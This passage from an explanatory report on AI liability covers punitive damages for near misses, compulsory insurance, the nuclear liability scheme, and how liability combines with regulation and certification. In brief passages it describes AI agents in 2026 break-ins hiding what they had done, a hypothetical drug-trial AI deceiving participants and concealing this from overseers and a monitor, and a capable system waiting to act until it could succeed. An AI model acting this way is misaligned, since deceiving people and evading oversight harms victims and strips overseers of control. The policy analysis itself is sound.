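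The directive covers only part of the problem. Only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and lost or corrupted data that the victim didn't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the people who lost money to the fraudulent agent in Weil's example would probably get nothing. Models still in testing would probably fall outside it too. In most countries a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may matter for a technology whose failures regularly surprise its makers.

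A companion proposal would have helped with claims outside the directive. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for cases that depend on fault under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The victim would still have had to prove fault, so the proposal would not have closed the gap that Weil describes. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Businesses harmed by AI systems, and people who lose only money, must therefore still rely on national laws written mostly for human wrongdoers.

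### Proving a case and finding a defendant

Most reforms make a case easier to prove once the victim knows whom to sue. The AI LEAD Act would let plaintiffs use circumstantial evidence to show that a product was defective if the harm was of a kind that ordinarily comes from a defect, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. They would not have to find the exact fault in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they would still have to know which model caused the harm.

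| Reform | Cost of finding the developer | Cost of proving the case |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2026 law on autonomous AI | Unchanged | Slightly lower, because one defence is gone |
| SB 358 | Unchanged | Lower when the user and intermediaries are innocent |
| CLAIM Act draft | Unchanged | Lower, because reasonable care is no defence |
| AI LEAD Act | Unchanged | Lower, because courts can infer a defect |
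| Revised EU directive | Little changed | Lower, through disclosure and presumptions |
| Prompt disclosure of incidents | Lower | Lower, if the reports describe what went wrong |
| Records or identifiers that link agents to their developers | Lower | Lower for causation |

The European disclosure rules do little to help victims find out who harmed them, because a victim must already have a plausible claim against a particular company to use them. American plaintiffs have somewhat more scope, since many courts let them sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records from internet companies to identify the defendant. But they still need evidence that leads to someone who has those records.

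Making claims easier to prove may not be enough if victims often cannot trace the developer, as a rough calculation shows. In the earlier example, a precaution costing 3 halved a 10 per cent chance of doing harm of 100. A strictly liable firm took the precaution only if it had at least a 60 per cent chance of paying for the harm. Suppose a reform spares victims from proving breach, and they have an independent 90 per cent chance of proving each of the four other elements. They would then win about 66 per cent of the cases they brought, which is enough if they can always trace the developer. If they can trace it only half the time, its chance of paying falls to 33 per cent and it skips the precaution. They would have to trace it more than 91 per cent of the time for it to take the precaution.

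Making developers pay more often could also make them less willing to disclose harm their systems have done. Suppose a developer discovers that its agents have done $50 million of harm, and the victims have a 20 per cent chance of tracing it to the developer without help. If disclosure means paying in full, keeping quiet saves the developer $40 million on average. To make disclosure cheaper, a court would have to add a penalty of more than $200 million if it caught the developer hiding the harm.

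The White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately, but Eastland notes that it didn't specify what would happen if they failed to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins when it was still unclear whether any court would make them pay. They might be slower to come forward if, under a law like SB 358 or the CLAIM Act, they would almost certainly have to pay and faced no penalty for staying silent.

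## Could liability deter a disaster too large for any developer to pay for?

Even if victims could always trace a harmful AI system to its developer and prove their case, they could collect no more than the developer owned. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, Weil calls harms that could not be compensated in practice "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from working, leaving no court to order payment, and losses that no company or insurer could cover, such as a million deaths.

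Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion, and its new model has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. A safeguard that halved this chance would reduce the expected harm to other people by $1 billion, but the developer's expected damages by only $50 million. If the safeguard cost $100 million, the developer wouldn't buy it. This is the same judgment-proof problem as with the small Texas oil producers, on a much larger scale.

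On paper, some developers are worth more than $1 trillion. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at that valuation. Investors had valued it at $852 billion in March. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the market values of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the low trillions.

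A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by the number of shares, and most of that amount never reaches the company. If investors bought $30 billion of new shares in OpenAI at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the company would receive $30 billion, about 2 per cent of the valuation, and would soon spend much of it on chips and salaries. The rest of the valuation is what investors think its future profits are worth. After a disaster, customers might leave and governments might ban the product, so the shares would lose much of their value just when victims needed the money.

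Trout adds that a startup's main assets are its ideas and its staff, who can leave for a competitor. In 2025 he thought a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt several AI startups, but not the four giants, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. The giants would struggle to pay $1 trillion. Insurance wouldn't cover the difference, because Trout finds that no company's policies add up to more than about $20 billion. All US property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus capital of about $1.1 trillion, so one such disaster would use up nearly all of it.

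### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting damages before the disaster, since nobody could collect them in full afterwards. Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what compensates the victims, after a near miss. A near miss is an accident that is small enough for the developer to pay for but shows that a far larger disaster could have happened.

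In Weil's example, a company puts an AI system in charge of testing a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would make the company pay that too, so each participant would receive a further $20 million.

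A large developer could pay this bill of $2.01 billion, so the threat of it can influence what the developer does. But Weil's example leaves out a step. When the company deploys the system, it doesn't know that a near miss will happen. If the chance of one is 25 per cent, the company expects to pay only $500 million in punitive damages for a risk that costs other people $2 billion. To correct this, the court has to divide by the chance of a near miss. Let r be the chance of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, and m the chance of a near miss that ends in an award. The punitive damages should then be

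D = rL / m

| Chance of a near miss that ends in an award | Punitive damages needed | For each participant | Multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 |
| 25% | $8 billion | $80 million | 800 |
| 10% | $20 billion | $200 million | 2,000 |
| 2% | $100 billion | $1 billion | 10,000 |

If a developer can pay at most $20 billion, the remedy charges it for the whole risk only when m is at least 10 per cent. Weil made a similar point, without the arithmetic, when he told AXRP that each dangerous system needs to have a high probability of producing a near miss before it produces a catastrophe. If developers expect this, the near misses don't have to happen.

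### Two hundred times compensation

Even the smallest award in the table is 200 times the participants' compensation. The US Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate the constitutional right to due process. It rejected an award of 500 times compensation in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) and one of 145 times in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). In the second case, it added that few awards much above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. At nine times compensation, the drug company would pay $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 per cent of the $2 billion.

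The Court has not set a fixed limit, and it sometimes considers harm that could have happened. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld punitive damages of $10 million on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's fraud could have cost the victim millions. Weil could cite this precedent, but the Court said in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that the potential harm must be harm to the plaintiff, and that juries may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all of the $1 trillion loss would fall on people outside the drug trial. If it fell equally on some 340 million Americans, the 100 participants' share of the $2 billion expected loss would be about $600 in total.

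Plaintiffs usually also have to show malice or recklessness to win punitive damages. A developer that tested its system and honestly thought it safe was probably neither malicious nor reckless. Weil replies that, in economic terms, punitive damages are meant to deter harm when compensation alone would deter too little, and that this can happen even when a company is careful. But he told AXRP that courts were unlikely to drop the requirement, and in his article he relies mainly on legislation.

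A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks a clear statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving developers fair warning. Fair warning would not answer the objection in the *Philip Morris* case, which is about whose harm the award reflects. A fine paid to the government would deter a developer just as well as damages paid to plaintiffs, and courts would not have to ask how much of the disaster the plaintiffs would have suffered. But the Constitution also forbids excessive fines, so courts would still have to decide how much a company should pay for a disaster that didn't happen.

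### Would small accidents come first?

Weil's remedy depends on dangerous systems causing limited harm before they cause a catastrophe. He thinks this is plausible because a system may have narrow goals, plan only a short way ahead or misjudge its chances of success. A system trying to take control of other computers might first defraud people online for money, and someone might shut it down at that stage. A more capable system might wait until it could succeed, in which case the most dangerous systems would be the least likely to cause a smaller harm first. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his remedy fails for disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller harms.

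Punitive damages for near misses can deter a disaster only if precautions against small accidents also make large ones less likely. Suppose the chance of a near miss is 10 per cent and the court sets punitive damages at $20 billion, so the developer expects to pay $2 billion. For $100 million, it can buy a filter that stops its systems from lying to the public. The filter cuts the chance of a near miss to 1 per cent and the expected damages to $200 million, so the developer buys it, even though it does nothing to prevent the disaster. The developer now pays for only a tenth of the risk it imposes on others, and the public is less likely to get a warning. A court that understood this would raise the award to $200 billion, which the developer couldn't pay.

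Weil told AXRP that he worried about developers preventing small accidents without solving the larger problem. He would have juries award higher punitive damages when the precautions that prevent a small accident would also make a disaster less likely. That would reduce the reward for buying the filter, but juries would have to estimate how each precaution affects the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

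Juries would also have to estimate the risk. Weil expects each side to call experts, and he thinks mistakes in individual cases would matter little if juries were roughly right on average. But people can easily be wrong by a factor of ten about very small risks, and overestimates and underestimates by the same factor don't cancel out. Suppose the true risk is 0.2 per cent, and half of all juries put it at 2 per cent and half at 0.02 per cent. The first half would award $20 billion and the second half $200 million, for an average of $10.1 billion, about five times the correct award of $2 billion.

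Weil replies that everyone else has to make the same estimate. A regulator needs to know how large the risk is to decide how strict to be, and has to decide before any system has failed. A regulator writing safety rules must also know which precautions work. By contrast, a jury will have seen a particular system fail in a particular way, and experts can argue about what to learn from that failure.

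This is a good reply to someone who would have officials write detailed rules instead. It's less convincing as an argument against a licence, because officials only have to decide whether to allow the model. If the model would bring $500 million of benefits, they should refuse it whether the expected loss is $2 billion or $20 billion, so mistaking the first figure for the second does no harm. The same mistake would multiply a jury's award by ten. But if officials estimated a $2 billion expected loss at $200 million, they would wrongly approve the model.

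Weil also concedes that liability has limits even when near misses are common. Developers might move to countries with weaker laws, and victims would find it hard to collect from a foreign company with few local assets. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Liability would have little effect on a government that took over the leading developers. Developers may also be unable to keep foreign spies from stealing a model, however much they would owe in damages if it happened, so he thinks some rules and government help with security may be necessary.

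### Were the break-ins of 2026 near misses?

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 resemble Weil's example in several ways. The developers hadn't asked for them, the damage was probably small enough to pay for, and OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done. The break-ins also showed that developers could lose control of systems with serious hacking skills.

A jury would still have to decide how close those systems had come to something much worse. If it thought there had been a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 million. At one in 1,000, it would be $1 billion. The break-ins don't show which probability is more accurate. OpenAI could argue that its agents were trying only to do well in a hacking test, not to shut down a hospital or a power grid. The plaintiffs could answer that OpenAI didn't know beforehand where its agents would stop. Weil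 would make some allowance for developers that could show good reason to be confident their systems had narrow goals, but he doubts that many could.

The break-ins were near misses in that they revealed a dangerous kind of failure, but they are much weaker evidence that a $1 trillion disaster was likely. The remedy also needs a willing plaintiff, and Hugging Face didn't join the lawsuit over the attack on its own systems.

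Large punitive damages would give victims more reason to sue, but also developers more reason to hide incidents. In the drug trial, the company could save up to $2.01 billion by hiding harm, instead of $10 million, so the penalty for hiding it would also have to rise.

### Showing that you could pay

A government can let firms operate only if they could pay for at least some of the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005) compares two such rules in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A minimum asset requirement bars anyone who owns less than a set amount. Compulsory liability insurance lets them operate if they buy enough insurance to cover the difference.

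Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance she expects to lose only $1,000. If the law makes her buy $500,000 of cover, she pays a premium of $5,000, so she is less likely to take part in an activity that isn't worth its risk. She may also be more careful. Cutting the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point would save her $100 if she were uninsured, but it would take $500 off her premium if the insurer could see that she had reduced the risk.

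If the insurer can't see a policyholder's precautions, insurance makes her less careful. Her premium stays the same whatever she does, and paying it leaves her with less to lose. In another of Shavell's examples, someone with $200,000 who faces a $1 million liability pays a $30,000 premium, so an accident can now cost him only the remaining $170,000.

A minimum asset requirement avoids that problem but can exclude people who should take part. Suppose an activity has a 10 per cent chance of doing harm of 100, so the expected harm is 10. A third of the people who might take part would gain 15 from it and the rest only 5, so only those who would gain 15 should go ahead. To deter the others, the government must require assets of 50, because anyone with less than that expects to lose less than 5. But the rule also excludes people who would gain 15 and own less than 50. If the government instead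 requires insurance cover of 100, the premium is 10. Only people who would gain 15 will pay that, and they need assets of only 10 to do so.

Shavell thinks requiring insurance for the full harm would work well for firms if insurers could observe their precautions, because firms can borrow against future profits to pay the premiums. But no such policy exists for a $1 trillion disaster. A requirement to hold $1 trillion in available assets would shut down every AI developer. A $20 billion requirement would exclude most startups, but in Shavell's model it would not make the remaining companies more careful.

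### No cover, no deployment

Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance and require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer sold it an affordable policy or its investors put up enough money to replace one. He suggested on the AXRP podcast that a regulator could decide how much cover each model needed instead of whether to license it.

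This rule would work like a licence issued by insurers, because a developer would need an insurer's agreement before it could start. Insurers have some advantages over officials, because they lose money if they approve a dangerous model and give up a premium if they refuse a safe one. They can also raise the price instead of refusing. And they would check the judgment of a developer who didn't believe in the danger, which the threat of damages alone might not do.

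However, an insurer pays for losses only up to the limit of its policy. If a model has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an insurer that sells $20 billion of cover expects to pay $40 million. A premium based on this figure would charge the developer for only 2 per cent of the $2 billion expected loss. The insurer would also have no reason to reward a precaution that only cut the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion, because it would still pay $20 billion, just as a firm that would go bankrupt in either case has no reason to take the precaution.

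An insurance requirement would be as hard to time as a licence. If it applied only at deployment, it would miss accidents during testing, but if it applied before training, insurers would have to judge a model that didn't exist yet.

Compulsory insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that premiums won't reflect the risk if the law exempts developers from paying for the harm. For example, if Congress shielded every developer that published a safety plan from liability, insurers would have little reason to check whether the plan worked.

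### When insurers make firms safer

Insurers can keep their customers careful by charging risky ones more, inspecting their work, refusing to cover them or paying for safety research. Trout examines when these efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages.

He finds that insurance has the most potential to improve safety where rare accidents could do great harm to people outside the industry. This is more likely when insurers specialise in one industry, and especially when their customers own them. Competition can discourage insurers from improving safety, because one that pays to make a customer safer may then lose the customer to a cheaper rival. In new markets, insurers also tend to sell small policies and use the claims they receive to work out the right price, which they can't do when a single claim could ruin them.

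Trout thinks insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but only if the government intervenes. He blames developers' inability to pay for a disaster less than he blames the race for customers, overconfident founders, and the fact that rivals can benefit from safety research without paying for it. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

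Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance for only a few leading developers, covering only specified catastrophes. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover. Insurers could not exclude those catastrophes, and developers could not buy the policies from their own subsidiaries. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars, at a price of 6 to 10 per cent of that amount, but that hardly any would go much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool if the developers refused. He expects a looser rule, requiring perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents, to achieve very little.

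Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the subject, although he reports that the company did not fund the study. His argument also implies that the premium would do little by itself. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million, and developers unmoved by having to hold $20 billion in cash would hardly change course over that. Any improvement in safety would have to come mostly from inspections and conditions in the insurance policy.

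Whether insurers could judge the risk is uncertain. A 1981 study found that nuclear insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. In 1992, a review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But before the attacks of September 2001, insurers had covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought of, but not those that surprise everyone.

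Schwarcz and Wolff, two critics whose work Trout discusses, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, because insurers do this poorly for cybersecurity. Trout replies that insurers could at least charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale or in riskier industries. Higher premiums would discourage excessive activity even if they did little to make developers more careful. He also thinks developers could lend their engineers to a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear companies have lent theirs to an industry safety body.

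### Leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations provide good evidence that insurers can reduce accidents. US law requires the owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for a leak. Many states helped them by setting up public funds, which typically charged owners similar fees whatever the condition of their tanks. In the mid-1990s, Michigan's fund ran out of money and owners had to turn to private insurers.

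In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Yin, Kunreuther and White compared leaks before and after the switch to private insurance with leaks in nearby states. They estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. Insurers charged more for old tanks that were likely to leak, which gave owners a reason to replace or close them.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), explain why other policies had worked less well. Small stations could go bankrupt instead of paying for a leak, and officials had too few inspectors to check whether every owner was following the safety rules. Checking that an owner has insurance is much easier, and the insurer then has its own reason to find out about the tank.

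But fuel tanks are unusually easy to insure. An insurer can ask about a tank's age and material and, as with Texas oil wells, can learn from thousands of past leaks. Federal law also usually required $1 million of cover, far more than most leaks cost to clean up, so insurers bore most of the harm they were pricing. The same approach might work for common AI accidents, such as agents that delete strangers' files, but insurers would have no such record for an AI disaster.

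### What insurers will cover now

According to Trout, insurance brokers in late 2025 generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. The policies offered less protection against catastrophes. He thought they almost certainly excluded acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limited how much the insurer would pay for any one mistake. Insurers had begun to exclude more AI risks, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US policies, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

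Some insurers saw AI risks as a new market instead. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian startup, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that cover losses caused by faulty AI tools. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion loss.

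### The nuclear bargain

The United States already has an insurance scheme for nuclear power, an industry whose worst accident could bankrupt any company in it. In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't provide it. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required plant owners to buy insurance, limited their liability, and promised public money for some losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to sell the policies.

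A second layer of payments from the industry has since replaced public money. Since 2024, the owner of a large nuclear plant has had to carry $500 million of insurance for harm to outsiders. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, this adds about $15 billion, and a possible 5 per cent surcharge brings the total to a little over $16 billion. The law caps liability at that amount. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if losses are greater, and in 2024 it extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

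The same policies cover anyone who may be legally responsible, including a plant's suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which company has enough money to pay them. A reactor also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it can operate, and the commission inspects it afterwards. The insurers send their own engineers to inspect the plants and charge more for those they consider riskier. Trout reports that the insurers' ratings tend to agree with the commission's assessments.

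Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm to outsiders. The insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors share the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company that owns only the damaged reactor pays 1 per cent of the harm, the same as the owner of any other single reactor. It also loses its plant, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. Sharing the bill makes every owner worry about the others' mistakes too. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

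Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that this might be a model for AI. If five leading developers shared a second layer of $15 billion, each could owe $3 billion for a rival's accident. They would then have reason to object to a reckless rival, and they employ most of the people who could recognise the danger. Victims would also have a fund to claim from if the responsible developer went bankrupt. But developers would have to reveal secrets to competitors, and five companies make a much smaller pool than the owners of 95 reactors. Shared flaws could also cause several accidents at once.

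Weil opposes copying the scheme, mainly because of the cap. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, while nobody knows what rules would make an extremely capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes, so they have a reason to look for new precautions. In his view, the nuclear scheme makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He also blames the licensing rules, which Congress strengthened in 1974, for almost stopping the growth of nuclear power.

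The cap's effect on deterrence depends on how rich the developer is. A startup that could pay only $10 billion could lose all of it with or without a $16 billion cap, so the cap wouldn't change its behaviour. A company that could pay $400 billion would be spared up to $384 billion. The cap would therefore weaken liability most for the largest developers, which liability could otherwise deter best. Trout is less worried because he thinks further liability above some level of damages would hardly make anyone safer.

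Congress could require the pooled insurance without the cap on liability. Insurers would still limit the payout on each policy, and the developer would have to pay the rest until it ran out of money. This would preserve more of the deterrent than the nuclear scheme does, but a fund of $16 billion would cover only 1.6 per cent of a $1 trillion disaster.

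## How can liability and prior permission be combined?

The owner of a nuclear plant needs a licence to run it and must also pay for accidents, up to a limit. Drug makers need approval to sell a medicine and can still be sued over it. Such combinations are very common. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) therefore found it odd that economists usually treated regulation and liability as alternatives and recommended whichever cost less to run.

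### A lower standard backed by liability

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives regulation and liability one weakness each. The regulator can't tell firms apart, so it must set the same standard of care for all. Firms know how much harm they could do, but liability gives them too little reason to prevent it, because victims may not sue and firms may not be able to pay in full.

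In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. Without lawsuits, the regulator does best by requiring every firm to spend $86.12 on care, which is the right amount for a firm whose accident would do the average harm of $55,000. Safer firms then have to spend too much, and more dangerous firms spend too little because they have no reason to exceed the standard.

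Now suppose that firms must also pay for harm, each has assets of $80,000, and victims sue 90 per cent of the time. Most firms will then spend more than $70 on care without being told to. A standard of $70 affects only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, and $70 is the right amount for the average firm in that group. The regulator no longer has to make the safest firms spend too much on care to restrain the others.

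| Firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Best standard | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so the best standard is the same as if nobody could sue. An AI developer that could pay only $50 billion towards a $1 trillion disaster is probably in this position, since liability makes it act as though the disaster would cost a twentieth as much. To prevent such a disaster, a government would have to set its safety rules as if there were no lawsuits. For smaller harms, such as an AI agent defrauding strangers, it could set a lower standard and rely on liability for the rest.

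Shavell also considers a regulator that knows more than firms do about a hidden danger. Firms expect the danger to add $10,000 to the harm, but only the regulator knows the true figure. If it is $20,000, the best standard rises from $70 to $81. If it is zero, the fear of lawsuits already makes firms too careful, and the regulator should set no standard. An agency with secret intelligence about weapons could have this kind of advantage over an AI developer. However, the model leaves out administrative costs, and a government that uses both liability and regulation has to pay for courts and inspectors.

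### When nobody knows what courts will require

Kolstad and his co-authors set aside the possibility that firms go bankrupt or avoid being sued. In their model, firms are liable for negligence but don't know how much care a court will demand. They give genetic engineering as an example of a technology too new for anyone to be sure.

This uncertainty encourages a firm to take too much care, because spending a little more makes it less likely to fall short of the court's standard and have to pay for the whole accident. But it also encourages too little care, because a firm that might escape liability anyway expects to save less than the value of the harm it prevents.

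Let C(x) be the cost of care, A(x) the expected harm, and R(x) the chance that a court will require more than x. Let q(x) be the rate at which that chance falls as the firm spends more. The firm minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x), so it stops spending where

C′(x) = −A′(x)R(x) + A(x)q(x)

The first term on the right is the harm that a little more care would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the firm would have to pay for that harm. The second is what the firm gains from being less likely to be found negligent.

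Suppose a developer ought to spend $50 million on safety. At that point $10 million of expected harm remains, and each further $1 million of spending would cut that harm by about a tenth, which is barely worthwhile. If the developer thinks a court will require between $45 million and $55 million, with every amount equally likely, it spends about $52 million. If it thinks the court could require anything from $10 million to $90 million, it spends only about $46 million.

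If a regulator now orders developers to spend at least $40 million, the developer in the model concludes that no court will accept less, so it expects the court to require between $40 million and $90 million. It then spends $50 million, which is the right amount. If the regulator had demanded $50 million, the developer would have spent about $52 million. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a minimum standard should be lower than the ideal level of care when firms can also be sued. If uncertainty already makes firms too careful, any minimum that affects them makes the outcome worse.

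Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, regarded the argument as a conjecture and added an assumption to complete it. Schmitz later made the more basic objection that the regulator in this model knows the ideal level of care, so it could order that level and dispense with lawsuits. The model is therefore better at explaining how strict a regulator should be when lawsuits exist than why lawsuits should exist.

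### Ruling out the cheapest choice

A modest standard can also help with firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, point out that under negligence such a firm must often choose between two extremes. It can take all the care a court would require and owe nothing, or take very little and let bankruptcy limit its losses.

Suppose an accident would do harm of 100 and the firm has assets of 40. With no precautions, the chance of an accident is 10 per cent, so the firm expects to lose 4. Full precautions would protect it from liability but cost 4.5, so it does nothing. A basic precaution costing 2 would cut the chance only to 8 per cent. By itself, this has no net benefit to society, because it costs 2 and prevents expected harm of 2.

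But if a regulator makes the basic precaution compulsory, the firm can no longer spend nothing. It can spend 2 and still expect to lose about 3 in damages, or spend 4.5 and owe nothing, so it chooses full precautions. The regulator doesn't have to know exactly how much care is best, because any rule that makes the careless option expensive enough would work. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci add that officials don't have to catch every violation, since the threat of lawsuits also gives firms a reason to obey.

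This only works if the firm has enough assets to lose. If its assets were 20, it would expect to lose less than 4 after taking the basic precaution, so it would take no further precautions.

### Should obeying the regulator protect a firm?

Most American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety rule as negligence in itself, if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Obeying the rule is evidence that the firm was careful, but a court can still decide that a reasonable firm would have done more. Legislators can change this by fully protecting compliant firms from lawsuits, or by telling courts to presume that those firms were careful unless the victim shows otherwise.

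Suppose a developer follows every rule but still expects to do $20 million of harm to other people each year. An extra safeguard that no rule requires would cost $3 million and halve the harm, saving society $7 million overall. Assume that victims can trace the harm, and that a court would always find that a developer with the safeguard had been careful.

| Effect of obeying the rules | Chance of paying without the safeguard | Expected damages without it | Expected damages with it | Does the developer buy it? |
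|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection | 0% | None | None | No |
| Presumption of care | 10% | $2 million | None | No |
| Evidence of care | 30% | $6 million | None | Yes |
| None, under strict liability | 100% | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |

The percentages are only illustrations. The developer would buy the safeguard if victims could overcome the presumption more than 15 per cent of the time. In an ordinary negligence case, victims already have to prove that the developer was careless, so a weak presumption may change little. A presumption matters more if the law demands unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if judges use it to dismiss cases before victims can see the developer's documents.

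Full protection undoes the benefit of combining the two instruments in Shavell's model, because no firm would have a reason to exceed the standard and the regulator would have to raise it back to $86.12. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such protection would freeze safety practices while people still know little about how to make AI safe. They would consider it for developers that follow certain rules, but oppose a broad shield like Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

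The case for protection is strongest when the regulator's standard is about right and further lawsuits would mostly punish careful firms by mistake. Protection can also persuade firms to join a voluntary scheme, and two recent proposals included it for this purpose.

### Certification in exchange for immunity

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could choose a certifier, meet its safety and security standards, and undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that a user caused by misusing its models.

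Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, argues that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company for it. Intelligence has even more uses, so a developer could be blamed for almost anything people do with it. Plaintiffs would also tend to sue the richest company involved rather than the one most at fault, and judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arose. Ball adds that only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85 per cent in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

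The comparison with telephones is useful but incomplete, because a phone company can't easily block fraudulent calls, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help with fraud and can watch for users who try to get around its refusals. Ball accepts that developers should take such precautions and would rely on certifiers to require them. He also notes that the government regulates many of the older industries heavily in return for protecting them.

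His protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose own model escaped during testing and harmed strangers. Hugging Face could therefore still sue over the 2026 attack. But if a criminal used a certified company's agent to shut down a hospital, the hospital would usually have no claim against the company, even if the company had been negligent, though not grossly so.

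Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. Careful developers would have a reason to avoid a certifier with reckless clients. But companies that had done nothing wrong would also lose protection, so officials might hesitate to revoke a licence. The threat would deter developers less if they lost protection only for harm that happened after the revocation.

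Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, developers could have a presumption of care or no protection at all. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, an essay on his proposal, considers such a limit essential but suggests setting it much lower, at two or three times $23.8 million, the median award in American cases where juries award more than $10 million. The essay also proposes that certifiers put up money that they would lose if they certified badly. This would give certifiers more to lose than future fees, but still leave developers with little reason to prevent ordinary misuse beyond what their certifier required.

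### How SB 813 lost its shield

California considered a similar bargain. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a bill to let private organisations certify AI models. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm done by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill would have given certified developers only a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

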